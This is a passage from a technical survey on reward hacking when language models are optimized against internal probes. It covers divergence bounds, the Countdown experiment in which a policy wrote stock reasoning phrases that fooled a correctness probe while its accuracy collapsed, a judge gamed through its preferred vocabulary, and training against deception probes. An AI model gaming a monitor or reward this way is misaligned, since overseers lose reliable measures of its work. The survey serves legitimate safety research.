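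### Putting proxy and gold on one scale

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that the gap between proxy and gold depends on the proxy's units and offset. He suggests reporting how much the gap has grown since the start, alongside both curves.

When the proxy is a probe, the main choice is whether to plot raw scores or probabilities. Raising an answer's raw score from 2 to 4 raises its probability from 0.88 to 0.98, and raising it further to 8 adds only another 0.02. The gap between proxy and gold therefore seems to grow throughout a plot of raw scores, while a probability curve levels off near 1 even if optimization keeps raising the raw scores. Probabilities are better for comparison with a gold such as the share of honest answers, but raw scores show whether optimization is still having an effect.

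Raw scores have to be converted to probabilities before averaging. For example, two answers with raw scores of 10 and −2 average 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.98. Their actual probabilities are nearly 1 and 0.12, which average 0.56.

Percentiles are a poor unit for the proxy score in best-of-*n*. If no answers tie, the selected answer's average percentile rank among the original policy's answers is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 0.94 for the best of 16. This holds for any probe, including one with random weights, so the proxy curve would contain no information about the probe.

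The 2022 formulas don't keep a predicted success rate between 0% and 100%. Suppose a policy starts with 40% of its programs passing hidden tests, and the best-of-*n* formula fits the gain with α = 0.3 and β = 0.05. The predicted pass rate peaks at 85% at 9 nats, returns to 40% at 36 nats, and falls below zero after about 51 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula also falls without limit. The real curve has to flatten somewhere, so a good fit over part of the range doesn't justify extrapolating. An experimenter can instead fit the log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which has no bounds, but the fit becomes unstable when nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail.

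With a frozen reader, the divergence limits how fast the gap can grow. Wahi derives the limit from Pinsker's inequality, by which the probability of any event differs between two policies by at most √(KL/2). If the proxy's error on any answer lies within a range of width *M*, the gap can grow by at most

*M*√(KL/2).

When proxy and gold both lie between 0 and 1, the error lies between −1 and 1, so *M* is 2. At 0.02 nats, the gap can have grown by at most 0.2. At 2 nats, the limit is 2, which is already the most the gap could grow given the error's range.

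This limit doesn't apply to a live reader, because its error on a given answer can change during training. The limit can therefore be used to test for such a change. If the gap between a live reader and the gold has grown by 0.4 at 0.02 nats, and sampling noise can't explain it, then the scores of fixed texts must have changed.

### The shapes a gold curve can take

The gold curve isn't always an inverted U. If the proxy always equals the gold plus a constant, it ranks every answer correctly, and selecting by proxy score can't lower the gold. For example, if a probe overstated honesty by 0.2 on every answer, best-of-*n* would still pick the most honest one.

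The policy with the highest average proxy score for a given KL penalty gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to π₀(*y*)e^(λ*r*(*y*)), where *r* is the proxy score and λ grows as the penalty weakens. The derivative of the answer's log-probability with respect to λ is *r*(*y*) minus the average of *r*. The slope of the average gold score with respect to λ is therefore the covariance of gold and proxy scores over the answers this policy currently gives, so the average gold score rises while that covariance is positive and falls once it turns negative. A correlation measured before training determines only the initial slope.

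Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four regimes: steady improvement, hacking (a rise followed by a fall), "reward grokking" (a fall followed by a rise) and immediate decline. Invented gold scores can illustrate all four. Let *u* be an answer's proxy rank, from 0 to 1. Under best-of-*n* the average of *u*^*k* is *n*/(*n* + *k*), which gives these average gold scores:

| Gold score | *n* = 1 (0 nats) | *n* = 10 (1.4 nats) | *n* = 100 (3.6 nats) | *n* = 1,000 (5.9 nats) |
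|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| *u* − *u*^100 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 1 − *u* + *u*^100 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 1 − *u* | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

In the second row, gold follows the proxy closely up to about the 95th percentile and drops to zero at the very top. Khalaf and colleagues locate the peak by setting the derivative of the average gold score to zero:

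∫ *R*(*u*)(1 + *n* ln *u*)*u*^(*n*−1) d*u* = 0,

where *R*(*u*) is the gold score at rank *u* and the integral runs from 0 to 1. For this row the solution is *n* = 10. In practice they estimate *R*(*u*) from one batch of answers with both scores. An experimenter can therefore predict much of a best-of-*n* curve before running it, though a batch of 1,000 answers contains little information about the best of 10,000.

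Which answers the proxy misjudges can matter more than how badly it misjudges them. Wahi calculated the curves for an invented policy with five possible answers and an average gold score of 0.31. When the proxy overrated two rare, poor answers, the gold score under best-of-*n* rose to 0.68, then fell towards 0.10. When the proxy instead overrated the most common answer, which was worthless, the gold score had already dropped to 0.18 at *n* = 2. A probe that misjudges something the model does often can therefore lower the gold score from the start.

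Researchers also disagree about which curves show reward hacking. Khalaf and colleagues count any fall in the gold reward beyond the threshold at which it peaks. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires the gold reward to fall below the original policy's level. If the gold reward rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and then falls to 0.7, the policy has hacked its reward by the first definition but not the second. Reporting the gold reward at the start, peak and end avoids the ambiguity.

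### Heavy tails and linear probes

A small KL divergence doesn't always mean that the proxy score has changed little. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the proxy's scores under the original policy are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small divergence. Let *q*(*t*) be the probability of a score above *t*. The scores are heavy-tailed if *q*(*t*) eventually exceeds e^(−*at*) for every positive *a*, however small. The proof builds such a policy:

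1. Choose a gain *c* and a threshold *t* much larger than *c*.
2. Raise the probability of a score above *t* from *q*(*t*) to *c*/*t*, without changing the relative probabilities of answers on the same side of the threshold.
3. The average score rises by about *c* or more, since a fraction *c*/*t* of the answers now scores above *t*.
4. The answers above the threshold contribute (*c*/*t*) ln[(*c*/*t*)/*q*(*t*)] to the divergence, which is less than (*c*/*t*) ln[1/*q*(*t*)]. The contribution of the others tends to zero as *t* grows.
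5. Because the tail is heavy, ln[1/*q*(*t*)] is eventually less than *at*, so the contribution in step 4 is less than *ac*. This works for any *a*, so the divergence tends to zero.

For example, let *q*(*t*) = 1/*t*³ and *c* = 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the policy gives extreme answers 1% of the time instead of once in a billion. Its average proxy score rises by about 15, at a divergence of 0.15 nats. With a threshold of 100,000, the gain is the same but the divergence is only 0.0024 nats. If *q*(*t*) were e^(−*t*), which is light-tailed, the same construction would need about 10 nats for a gain of about 10. In the heavy-tailed case, the gold score hardly changes if it is light-tailed, because nearly all the answers are the same as before.

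Whether this can happen with a linear probe depends on what the probe reads and how the experimenter uses its score. RMSNorm limits an activation's length to the square root of its number of entries, or 64 for 4,096 entries. If a probe reads activations directly after this step and its weight vector has a length of 0.5, its score stays within 32 of its offset, and a bounded score can't have heavy tails. The raw residual stream has no such limit, so a few unusual tokens with very large activations could produce extreme scores. Scores from a frozen model and probe are still technically bounded, because a model with a finite context can read only finitely many texts. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* treats scores as effectively heavy-tailed if they follow a heavy-tailed distribution up to large enough values.

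Sampling may miss the extremes, so the paper also reports a search for token sequences with high rewards under one reward model. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This is reassuring for this reward model, but a stronger search might find sequences with higher rewards, and a probe would need its own check.

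A simple precaution is to reward the probe's probability instead of its raw score. With a frozen reader, the average probability can rise by at most √(KL/2), or 0.1 at 0.02 nats, though ordinary overoptimization is still possible. With a live reader on the raw stream, the raw score can rise with almost no KL even without heavy tails, because doubling the activations raises positive scores while barely changing the output.

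Cohen and colleagues describe a different problem that bounded rewards don't prevent. They study an idealized original policy that imitates trusted people by Bayesian prediction. In a situation unlike anything in its training data, this policy has to give some probability to every simple behaviour, including ones those people would never choose. An optimized policy can then behave normally until something new happens and pursue near-maximal reward from then on. This requires less divergence when the reward and the triggering event are simpler to describe. More training data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened before, so the required divergence grows, but extremely slowly. Current language models only approximate this kind of predictor, but the result is a reason to include unusual prompts in the average, because a policy that waits for a new event would have zero divergence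 on ordinary ones.

### The case for χ² divergence

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing the χ² (chi-squared) divergence,

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(*y*)²/π₀(*y*) − 1.

The χ² divergence equals the average of π(*y*)/π₀(*y*) − 1 over the optimized policy's answers, while KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. An answer that has become 1,000 times as likely therefore counts as 999 in χ² but only 6.9 in KL. In the example above, the policy that gives extreme answers 1% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats and a χ² divergence of about 100,000.

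Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the gold score. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and gold over the original policy's answers, and assume that it is positive. If each gain is in standard deviations of that score under the original policy,

gold gain ≥ (1/ρ)[proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)].

The proof is short. Shift and scale both scores so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the original policy. The proxy is then ρ times the gold plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder *Z*, which also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the gold. Solving for the gold gives

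gold gain = (1/ρ)[proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) E_π[*Z*]].

The average of *Z* under the new policy equals the original policy's average of (π/π₀ − 1)*Z*, which is at most √χ² by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

For best-of-*n* without ties, χ² is (*n* − 1)²/(2*n* − 1), or 7.3 at *n* = 16 and 49 at *n* = 100. Suppose the proxy scores are normally distributed and their correlation with the gold scores is 0.9. The best of 16 gains 1.77 standard deviations on the proxy, so the theorem guarantees a gold gain of at least 0.66. The best of 100 gains 2.51 on the proxy, but the lower bound on the gold gain is negative, so the theorem no longer rules out a decline. Gold could still rise at that point, and if gold and proxy were jointly normal, it would rise by 0.9 times the proxy's gain at any *n*.

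The experimental support is weaker than the theory. In one test, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one as gold. The original policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. With the best penalty strength for each divergence, the median score over five runs was 16.94 for χ² and 16.81 for KL. This difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs (0.27) but larger than that across the χ² runs (0.07).

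Like KL, χ² measures only changes in output, so it can miss internal changes that affect a readout. The theorem also assumes that each answer's score stays fixed, so it applies to frozen readers but not to live ones. χ² is hard to estimate from samples because a few rare answers can account for nearly all of it. It is promising as a penalty when training against a frozen reader, but KL remains the more practical axis for plots.

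### Diagnosing a run from four measurements

KL divergence measures how far the output has moved, but explaining a change in the proxy score takes more measurements. The table assumes that the experimenter trained the policy against a probe and has the live and frozen scores, the AUROC of a refitted probe on held-out labelled texts, and a gold score. "Flat" means no more change than between repeated runs, and "high" means close to the AUROC before training.

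| Live | Frozen | Refitted AUROC | Gold | What it suggests | What else could cause it | What would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | High | Up | Better answers | The gold shares the probe's errors | A different kind of gold on late answers |
| Up | Up | High | Down | Overoptimization through text that the original probe overrates | The gold fails on the policy's new style | Hand-labelling late answers |
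| Up | Flat | High | Flat | Drift in the activations | A real internal change that neither the text nor the gold reveals | The refitted probe's calibrated score on the same answers |
| Up | Flat | Near 0.5 | Flat or down | A linear probe can no longer read the concept | The old labels no longer fit what the policy believes | New labels and a non-linear probe |
| Flat | Up | High | Up | Better answers, with drift lowering the live score | Frozen reader and gold both favour the same surface features | The live score on the original model's answers |
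| Up | Down | High | Up | The policy has learned something the original model didn't know | Drift raises the live score while the frozen reader misjudges new text | Both readers' scores on facts planted during training |
| Up | Up | High | Flat near its maximum | The gold has no room left to rise | The policy has learned a harmless habit that the probe likes | Harder test questions |

In the third row, for example, the old probe might estimate that 90% of the policy's answers are honest, while the refitted one estimates 60%, the same as before training. Drift would then be the likely explanation. If the refitted probe also estimates 90%, the experimenter should seriously consider that something may have changed inside the model, and look for a more sensitive gold measure.

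Real runs will often combine the patterns in several rows. For example, a policy may write text that the probe overrates while its activations also drift. The live score then rises faster than the frozen score, and the gold score falls. The identity that splits the gap between the live and gold scores gives the contribution of each effect.

### Inferences that the curves don't support

Suppose the gold score peaks at 6 nats under best-of-*n* and at 20 nats under reinforcement learning with the same probe. The later peak doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because it uses more divergence for the same effect. Gao and colleagues advise against comparing methods by KL for this reason. The best-of-*n* figure may also be too high if it comes from the formula and many answers repeat. It is better to compare the gold scores that the two methods reach at the same proxy score. If the probe is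 a live reader, this comparison should use the frozen score, because drift can raise the live score under reinforcement learning but not under best-of-*n*.

A gold curve that hasn't turned down yet isn't evidence of safety at higher divergence. If one answer in 10,000 fools the probe completely, 100 samples have only a 1% chance of including one, so the gold score may rise smoothly up to *n* = 100. At 100,000 samples, the chance is above 99.99%. Reinforcement learning can go further by making such an answer common once it finds one. The experimenter can report only that the gold score did not decline over the range of divergence she tested, with this probe and this method.

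A growing gap between proxy and gold doesn't prove that the policy is gaming the probe. Suppose the proxy rises from 0.55 to 0.95 while the gold rises from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap has grown from 0.05 to 0.25, but the answers have improved, and ordinary noise in the probe could explain why the proxy rose faster. With a live reader, drift could also explain it. The gold curve also doesn't have to fall when the policy is gaming the probe. Wahi describes a production system in which a prompt change raised a judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the model's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. The scores show only that the two measures diverged. Finding the cause required reading the new prompt, which had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary.

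## Correctness and task-success readouts tested against exact outcomes

A program can check the answer to an arithmetic puzzle exactly, which removes most doubts about the gold score. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) used such puzzles to test one probe, both to select answers and as a reward. It is a Stanford course report without peer review and has only one training run per condition.

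### A probe for correct arithmetic

In the Countdown task, the model gets three or four numbers and a target, and must write an equation that uses each number once to reach the target. For 97, 11 and 46 with a target of 62, a solution is 97 − 46 + 11. A rule-based verifier gives 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 0 if it finds no equation.

The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model. Yeung and Ramaswamy started from a saved version already trained on example solutions (the starting checkpoint). They trained it against the verifier for 100 steps to produce the verifier-trained checkpoint. They used RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same prompt.

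The probe is a logistic regression on the layer-16 activation at the marker that ends the model's reasoning, just before it submits an equation. On 406 held-out puzzles, its AUROC was 0.904 for the starting checkpoint and 0.980 for the verifier-trained one. At random positions within the reasoning, it was only 0.562. By the end of its reasoning, the model has often tried an equation and written down the result, so the probe may partly be detecting that written result. A classifier given only the text would have tested this, but the report doesn't include one.

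Choosing the best of 16 answers by probe score raised the verifier-trained checkpoint's accuracy from 0.549 to 0.670. With 406 puzzles, the standard error of this difference is about 0.034 if we treat the two figures as independent, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 8.6 points with the same method. When the model answered only the half of the puzzles with the highest probe scores and abstained on the rest, its accuracy was 98%.

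### Ranking answers to the same question

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee such a gain. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) fitted a similar probe to Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems and measured an AUROC of 0.95. When the probe chose among 12 answers, its choice was correct 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. At least one of the 12 was correct on 88% of problems, so the probe often chose a wrong answer when a correct one was available. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's choice was correct 70% of the time, compared with 72% for a random choice.

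The usual AUROC compares answers to different questions, but best-of-*n* chooses among answers to the same question. Suppose a model solves easy problems 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, with equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only whether a problem is easy has an AUROC of 0.90. A random correct answer comes from an easy problem and a random wrong one from a hard problem 81% of the time, and ties contribute another 9 points. But the probe gives all answers to a given problem the same score, so it can't help choose among them. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) splits AUROC into within-problem and between-problem parts, and shows that any predictor given only the question scores exactly 0.5 on the within-problem part.

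Differences in how well probes separate correct from wrong answers to the same problem explain much of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues had 18 problems for which the 3-billion-parameter model gave both correct and wrong answers. The average probe scores for correct and wrong answers differed by 0.55 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores are normally distributed. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) measured within-problem AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.64 for two models, on about a thousand questions each, and found that selecting by probe nearly tied with majority voting. In Countdown, the average AUROC within a puzzle was 0.927. That is probably why selection worked there, but Yeung and Ramaswamy don't report majority voting on its own, so we can't tell how much of the gain needed a probe.

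Selecting from more answers hasn't yet produced a clear fall in accuracy. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, trained a linear readout on the activations of every layer and token. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems went as follows:

| Model | One answer | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
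| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 49.8% | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2% | 55.4% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.0% | 57.8% | 61.6% | 62.8% |

The one-point dip for the smallest model is well within sampling error. But 64 samples amount to a KL divergence of only about 3.2 nats, and reinforcement learning can reach much larger values.

### The same probe as a reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy next replaced the verifier's reward with the probe's estimated probability that the answer was correct. They trained for 100 steps from each checkpoint and recorded the verifier's score without using it in training. Run A began from the verifier-trained checkpoint, whose answers had been used to train the probe, and run B began from the starting checkpoint.

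| Step | A: KL | A: probe | A: verifier | B: KL | B: probe | B: verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0.00 | 0.471 | 0.298 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.15 | 0.863 | 0.190 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.553 | 0.525 | 0.20 | 0.925 | 0.207 |
| 40 | 0.23 | 0.687 | 0.528 | 0.28 | 0.957 | 0.215 |
| 60 | 0.26 | 0.947 | 0.385 | 0.29 | 0.990 | 0.203 |
| 99 | 0.37 | 0.991 | 0.321 | 0.54 | 0.990 | 0.166 |

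In run A, the verifier score held roughly steady for 40 steps and then collapsed. In run B, it had dropped by a third by step 20, while the probe score nearly doubled. Before training, the probe scores for run B's answers were already too high by 0.17 on average, which may be why that run failed sooner. With only one run of each kind, the difference in timing could also be due to chance.

The report's headline losses, 25 points for run A and 22 for run B, come from different measures. Run A's 25 points are the fall in the verifier's average score during training, which includes the 0.1 given for wrong but readable equations. Run B's 22 points are the fall in accuracy on held-out puzzles, from 0.290 to 0.073. Run A's accuracy on held-out puzzles fell 31 points, from 0.550 to 0.236.

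Both runs used ordinary policy gradient, with no gradient passing through the probe, although Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the policy as having "gradient access" to it. A readout can therefore fail badly as a reward even when the policy gets no gradients through it, which would be the most direct way to exploit it.

### What the policy learned to write

To find out what the probe was rewarding, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock phrase in the reasoning, such as "let me", "step by step", "therefore", and claims to have verified the result. In the verifier-trained checkpoint, 15% of answers contained at least three kinds, and the count correlated with correctness at 0.32. After run B, every answer contained at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. For the puzzle with 97, 11 and 46, the run B policy wrote that it would analyze the problem step by step, then submitted (97 −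 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137.

According to this explanation, the probe had learned a style that went with correct answers in its training data, and the policy then produced that style without the arithmetic. This is plausible but incomplete. The comparison is with the verifier-trained checkpoint rather than the one run B started from. The correlation also had to shrink once every answer had most of the phrases, because the number of phrases then varied little between answers. A direct test would be to insert the phrases into a fixed set of wrong answers and see whether the probe's score rises.

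Readouts can pick up form on other tasks too. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) looked for features that separated high-reward from low-reward mathematical reasoning, and concluded that these features mostly detected whether the solution was finished. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the others.

Yeung and Ramaswamy explain run A differently. They say the policy learned to ramble, submitting many answers in one output. But rambling after the reasoning can't have affected the probe's output, because the probe reads the activation at the end of the reasoning, which in this kind of language model depends only on the text up to that point. The reward therefore depended only on the reasoning, not on the equation the policy finally submitted. A policy could lose the ability to copy a good equation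 into its answer without losing reward.

### What the KL figures can support

The report doesn't make clear whether its KL divergence figures are per token or per answer. If they are in nats per answer, then under the limit on frozen readers, the average of any fixed score between 0 and 1 could have risen by at most √(0.15/2), or 0.27, by step 20 of run B. The probe score rose by 0.39, so either the figures are per token or the scores of fixed texts changed during training.

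Both explanations are possible. The report describes its reader as frozen, but the team reloaded it from the latest checkpoint in every round, so it was in effect live, with a short delay. Per-token averaging seems likelier to explain most of the discrepancy, because the style changed so much. If the 0.54 nats is an average per token, the total for a 200-token answer would be 108 nats, compared with at most 1.84 for best-of-16. The probe would then have worked for selection and failed as a reward because the amounts of optimization were very different.

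Without a score from the unchanged starting checkpoint, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap between probe and verifier comes from drift and how much from misjudged text. Misjudged text certainly accounts for some of it, because the verifier scores only the text and its score fell. Drift during the earlier training against the verifier did little harm to the probe's ranking, since a probe fitted on the starting checkpoint still had an AUROC of 0.953 on the verifier-trained one. But that training never rewarded the probe's score, so the result may not hold for training that does.

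### Rewards that keep the verifier

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried using the probe alongside the verifier, in two training runs from the starting checkpoint. One multiplied the two scores:

reward = verifier × probe.

A wrong equation then received a reward of at most 0.1, regardless of its probe score. After 100 steps, accuracy on the first equation submitted was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% after training on the verifier alone. The test used 16 answers to each of 500 puzzles. Answers to the same puzzle aren't independent, and with one answer per puzzle the gain was not statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.18), but the run does show that accuracy didn't collapse.

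The report says that this design structurally blocks the failure, which is too strong. Suppose one policy solves 60% of puzzles, with probe scores of 0.6 on its correct answers and 0.1 on its wrong ones. Its average reward is 0.36. Another solves only 45% but has a probe score of 0.95 on every answer, so its average reward is 0.48. Training would favor the less accurate policy. The product does limit the problem. The probe's score never exceeds 1, so a policy with accuracy *a* can't have an average reward above *a* + 0.1(1 − *a*). The reward at the end of the run was 0.555, which required an accuracy of at least 51%.

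The partial credit also lets some wrong answers beat correct ones. A correct equation with a probe score of 0.05 earns 0.05, while a wrong one with a score of 0.9 earns 0.09. *H²R* (2026) used a safer formula when it trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with extra reward for intermediate steps. A correct answer earned 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for its steps, and a wrong one earned nothing. Accuracy was 45.7% with this formula and 39.1% when wrong answers could also earn the extra reward. The formula would work with a probe, although the extra reward in this paper wasn't read from activations.

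In the other run, the policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, the probe chose four, and the rewards for those four came only from the verifier. Accuracy was 59.8%, again not a significant gain. The average number of equations submitted per output fell from 1.83 to 0.91, which Yeung and Ramaswamy describe as learning to commit early and get it right. That description is too generous, because an average below one means that at least 9% of outputs contained no equation. They also traced the surplus equations to a mismatch in how their evaluation software detected the end of an answer, so the count may not mean much.

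They propose another design that they never ran. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, and they would subtract the average probe score of those answers instead. This leaves the expected update unchanged. For any number *b* that doesn't depend on the answer *y*,

E[*b* ∇ln π(*y*)] = *b* Σ ∇π(*y*) = *b* ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1. The policy therefore gains nothing by raising its probe score. A bad probe could still make training noisier. If the probe gives 0.99 to every answer on a puzzle that the policy rarely solves, a correct answer gets an advantage of only 0.01 and a wrong one −0.89, so nearly all the updates consist of pushing down whatever the policy happened to sample.

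*SAEPO* (2026) also keeps the verifier's reward and uses sparse-autoencoder features to assign credit to individual tokens in an answer. It finds these features by comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question, which removes differences in question difficulty. Average accuracy improved for three language models on mathematics and programming tasks.

### Whether training made the direction causal

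A probe can decode information that the model doesn't use, so Yeung and Ramaswamy tested whether moving the activations along the probe's direction changed the answers. They took 97 prefixes, each containing a puzzle and the reasoning up to the end marker. To the layer-16 activation they added a vector in the probe's direction, with its length set to a multiple of the activations' average length. They then let the model finish and compared its accuracy with its accuracy when they added a random vector of the same length. They ran this test on the verifier-trained checkpoint and on the policy at the end of run A.

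| Strength | Before: probe | Before: random | Difference | After: probe | After: random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.567 | 0.639 | −0.072 | 0.253 | 0.211 | +0.041 |
| 1.0 | 0.598 | 0.577 | +0.021 | 0.253 | 0.170 | +0.083 |
| 2.0 | 0.515 | 0.546 | −0.031 | 0.175 | 0.227 | −0.052 |

The report treats the first three differences as a "null band" from −0.07 to +0.02. Since +0.083 lies outside this band, the report concludes that training made the direction partly causal.

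The sampling error is too large for this conclusion. The standard error of a difference between two accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, each from *n* independent trials, is

√{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/*n*}.

At strength 1.0, the standard error before training is 0.071. The report doesn't give the number of prefixes for the later test, but it used 100 in a companion test on the same policy. Assuming 97 prefixes again, the standard error is 0.058, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.03 to +0.20. The claim is about the change in this difference from +0.021 to +0.083, an increase of 0.062 with a standard error of 0.092. Because both directions used the same prefixes, the true standard errors may be somewhat smaller, but the report doesn't give the paired results needed to calculate them.

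The null band is only the range of three noisy measurements. If the probe's direction were no different from a random one, a difference above +0.02 would occur about 36% of the time at each strength. Accuracy without steering was 0.237, and most of the +0.083 difference comes from the random direction lowering it to 0.170. The probe's direction raised accuracy from 0.237 to only 0.253, which is one or two extra puzzles.

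The companion test steered along another direction that predicted correctness but hadn't been rewarded in training, and found a difference of −0.015 from random. Yeung and Ramaswamy take this as evidence that the effect is specific to the rewarded direction. But the two differences are 0.098 apart, with a standard error of about 0.085. The steering results justify repeating the experiment but aren't evidence of a causal change. Detecting a true difference of 0.083 80% of the time would take about 380 prefixes per condition.

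The results before training also don't prove that the model ignores its own information about correctness. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) studied another model trained on Countdown. Of its 576 attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens, 33 attended to the target number when the model reached a correct result. Disabling such heads could stop the model from verifying its answers. A model may therefore use the information through many components, even if pushing along one direction at one token changes little.

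### Reranking a robot's actions

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, tested readouts as a guide to success on robot tasks. The policy, Octo-Base, controls a robot by producing short sequences of movements called action chunks. It ran in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose gold score is whether the robot completes its task. Sparse-autoencoder features in the policy reflected the task and its stages, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. The experiment generated several candidate chunks and used these features to choose among them, without changing the policy's weights.

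The chosen chunks had much higher feature scores than random ones, but success didn't improve:

| Method | Successes on four seeds |
|---|---|
| Unmodified policy | 4 |
| The study's own sampler | 3 |
| Reranking by sparse-autoencoder features | 1 |
| Choosing chunks at random | 1 |
| Reranking by random features | 1 |

(A seed fixes the random choices in an episode, such as where objects start.)

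The title attributes the failure to Goodhart's law, but the random controls suggest another cause. If optimizing the features had caused the harm, choosing chunks at random should have done better than choosing them by features, but each method succeeded once. The way chunks were sampled or switched may have caused the failures, regardless of how the chunks were scored. The choice of seeds may also matter. If the experimenters picked seeds on which the unmodified policy was known to succeed, that policy would score four out of four by construction. No other method could beat it, and any method that drew new random actions would tend to do worse.

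Four episodes are also too few to estimate a success rate well. One success in four has a 95% interval from under 1% to 81%, so the features could be useless, harmful or quite helpful. The study shows that an internal reward can rise a lot without a visible gain in success, but not that the features lack useful information.

*Steering Your Generalists* (2024) reranked candidate actions with a learned value function, which estimates how much reward will follow an action. This raised the average success of all five policies tested in the same simulator, including Octo-Base. So neither the robot nor reranking in general explains the failure.

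The Countdown readout measured the outcome more directly than the robot readout. Yeung and Ramaswamy fitted their probe to thousands of answers with exact labels, and it ranked answers to the same puzzle well. The robot's sparse autoencoder learned its features without such labels, and a small pilot linked them to success. A feature that mainly detects the stage of a task could be associated with success across episodes, because successful episodes reach later stages, without distinguishing the best of several chunks at a given moment. Similarly, a probe that detects only whether a problem is easy can't rank answers to the same problem.

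A robot's bad choice can also affect its later choices, which doesn't happen in Countdown, where the probe chooses once among the finished answers to each puzzle. Each choice the robot makes changes the situation it faces next, so a mistake can lead to positions that neither the policy nor the features handle well.

Repeated choices also make selection stronger. If a reranker takes the best of 4 chunks, that choice has a divergence of about 0.64 nats. Over 20 such choices the total is 12.7 nats, as much as taking the best of roughly 900,000 complete episodes. The 4 and the 20 are invented, since the abstract doesn't give the number of candidates or choices. This accumulation can't explain why random choices also failed, but it shows why a reranker that compares only a few candidates at a time may optimize a robot's internal reward much harder than best-of-16 optimizes a probe.

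An experimenter could separate these explanations by saving a simulated state, trying each candidate chunk from it, and letting the unmodified policy finish the episode each time. If the feature score ranks the chunks that lead to success above the others, the readout is sound and the problem is how the reranker uses it. A ranking no better than chance would mean that the score never contained a useful signal for the reranker to optimize.

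## Harmfulness, toxicity and deception probes tested against judged behaviour

No program can check whether an answer is harmful or honest the way a verifier can check an equation, so experiments on these concepts use a judge, usually another language model, as the gold standard. In the most detailed of these experiments, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) trained models to be less harmful or more honest, using probes as the only signal for either property.

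### How the training worked

The harmfulness experiments started from two models that comply with harmful requests. Mistral 7B Instruct has no moderation mechanism, and the team had removed the direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct's activations that leads it to refuse. The honesty experiment used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

The harmfulness probes were trained on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from a public dataset, and each token was given the label of its answer. The simplest detector was one linear probe at layer 19. The most elaborate passed the activation through a non-linear layer and then applied 16 probes, flagging a token if any of them gave a positive score. The honesty detectors used activations from layers 20 to 35 and were trained on a dataset of honest and deceptive answers.

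At each step, the model answered eight prompts of each kind, and every token with a score of *z* added

max(0, 1 + *z*)

to the loss. (With 16 probes, the loss sums this over all of them.) This is a hinge loss. A score of 2 costs 3, a score of −0.4 costs 0.6, and a score of −1 or lower costs nothing. Training differentiated the loss through the probe and into the model's weights, so it included the readout term that ordinary policy gradient lacks. To protect the model's other abilities, the team added a second loss, β × KL(π₀‖π), on answers to a fixed set of harmless prompts. They set β to 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models. The harmfulness runs lasted 50 steps and the honesty runs 30.

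### Fixed and updated probes

Libon and colleagues compared three ways of handling the probe during training. The first keeps the probe's weights fixed. The paper calls this probe "frozen", although it still reads from the model as the model changes. The second continues to fit the probe after every change to the model. The third fits a new probe from scratch after every change.

With fixed probes, the loss went to zero while the StrongREJECT score stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe. This score is a judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how much usable help an answer gives with a harmful request. Updated probes lowered it much further. The team chose the least harmful step of each run that kept at least 95% of the model's utility (its average on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following), then tested that version on 40 new harmful prompts:

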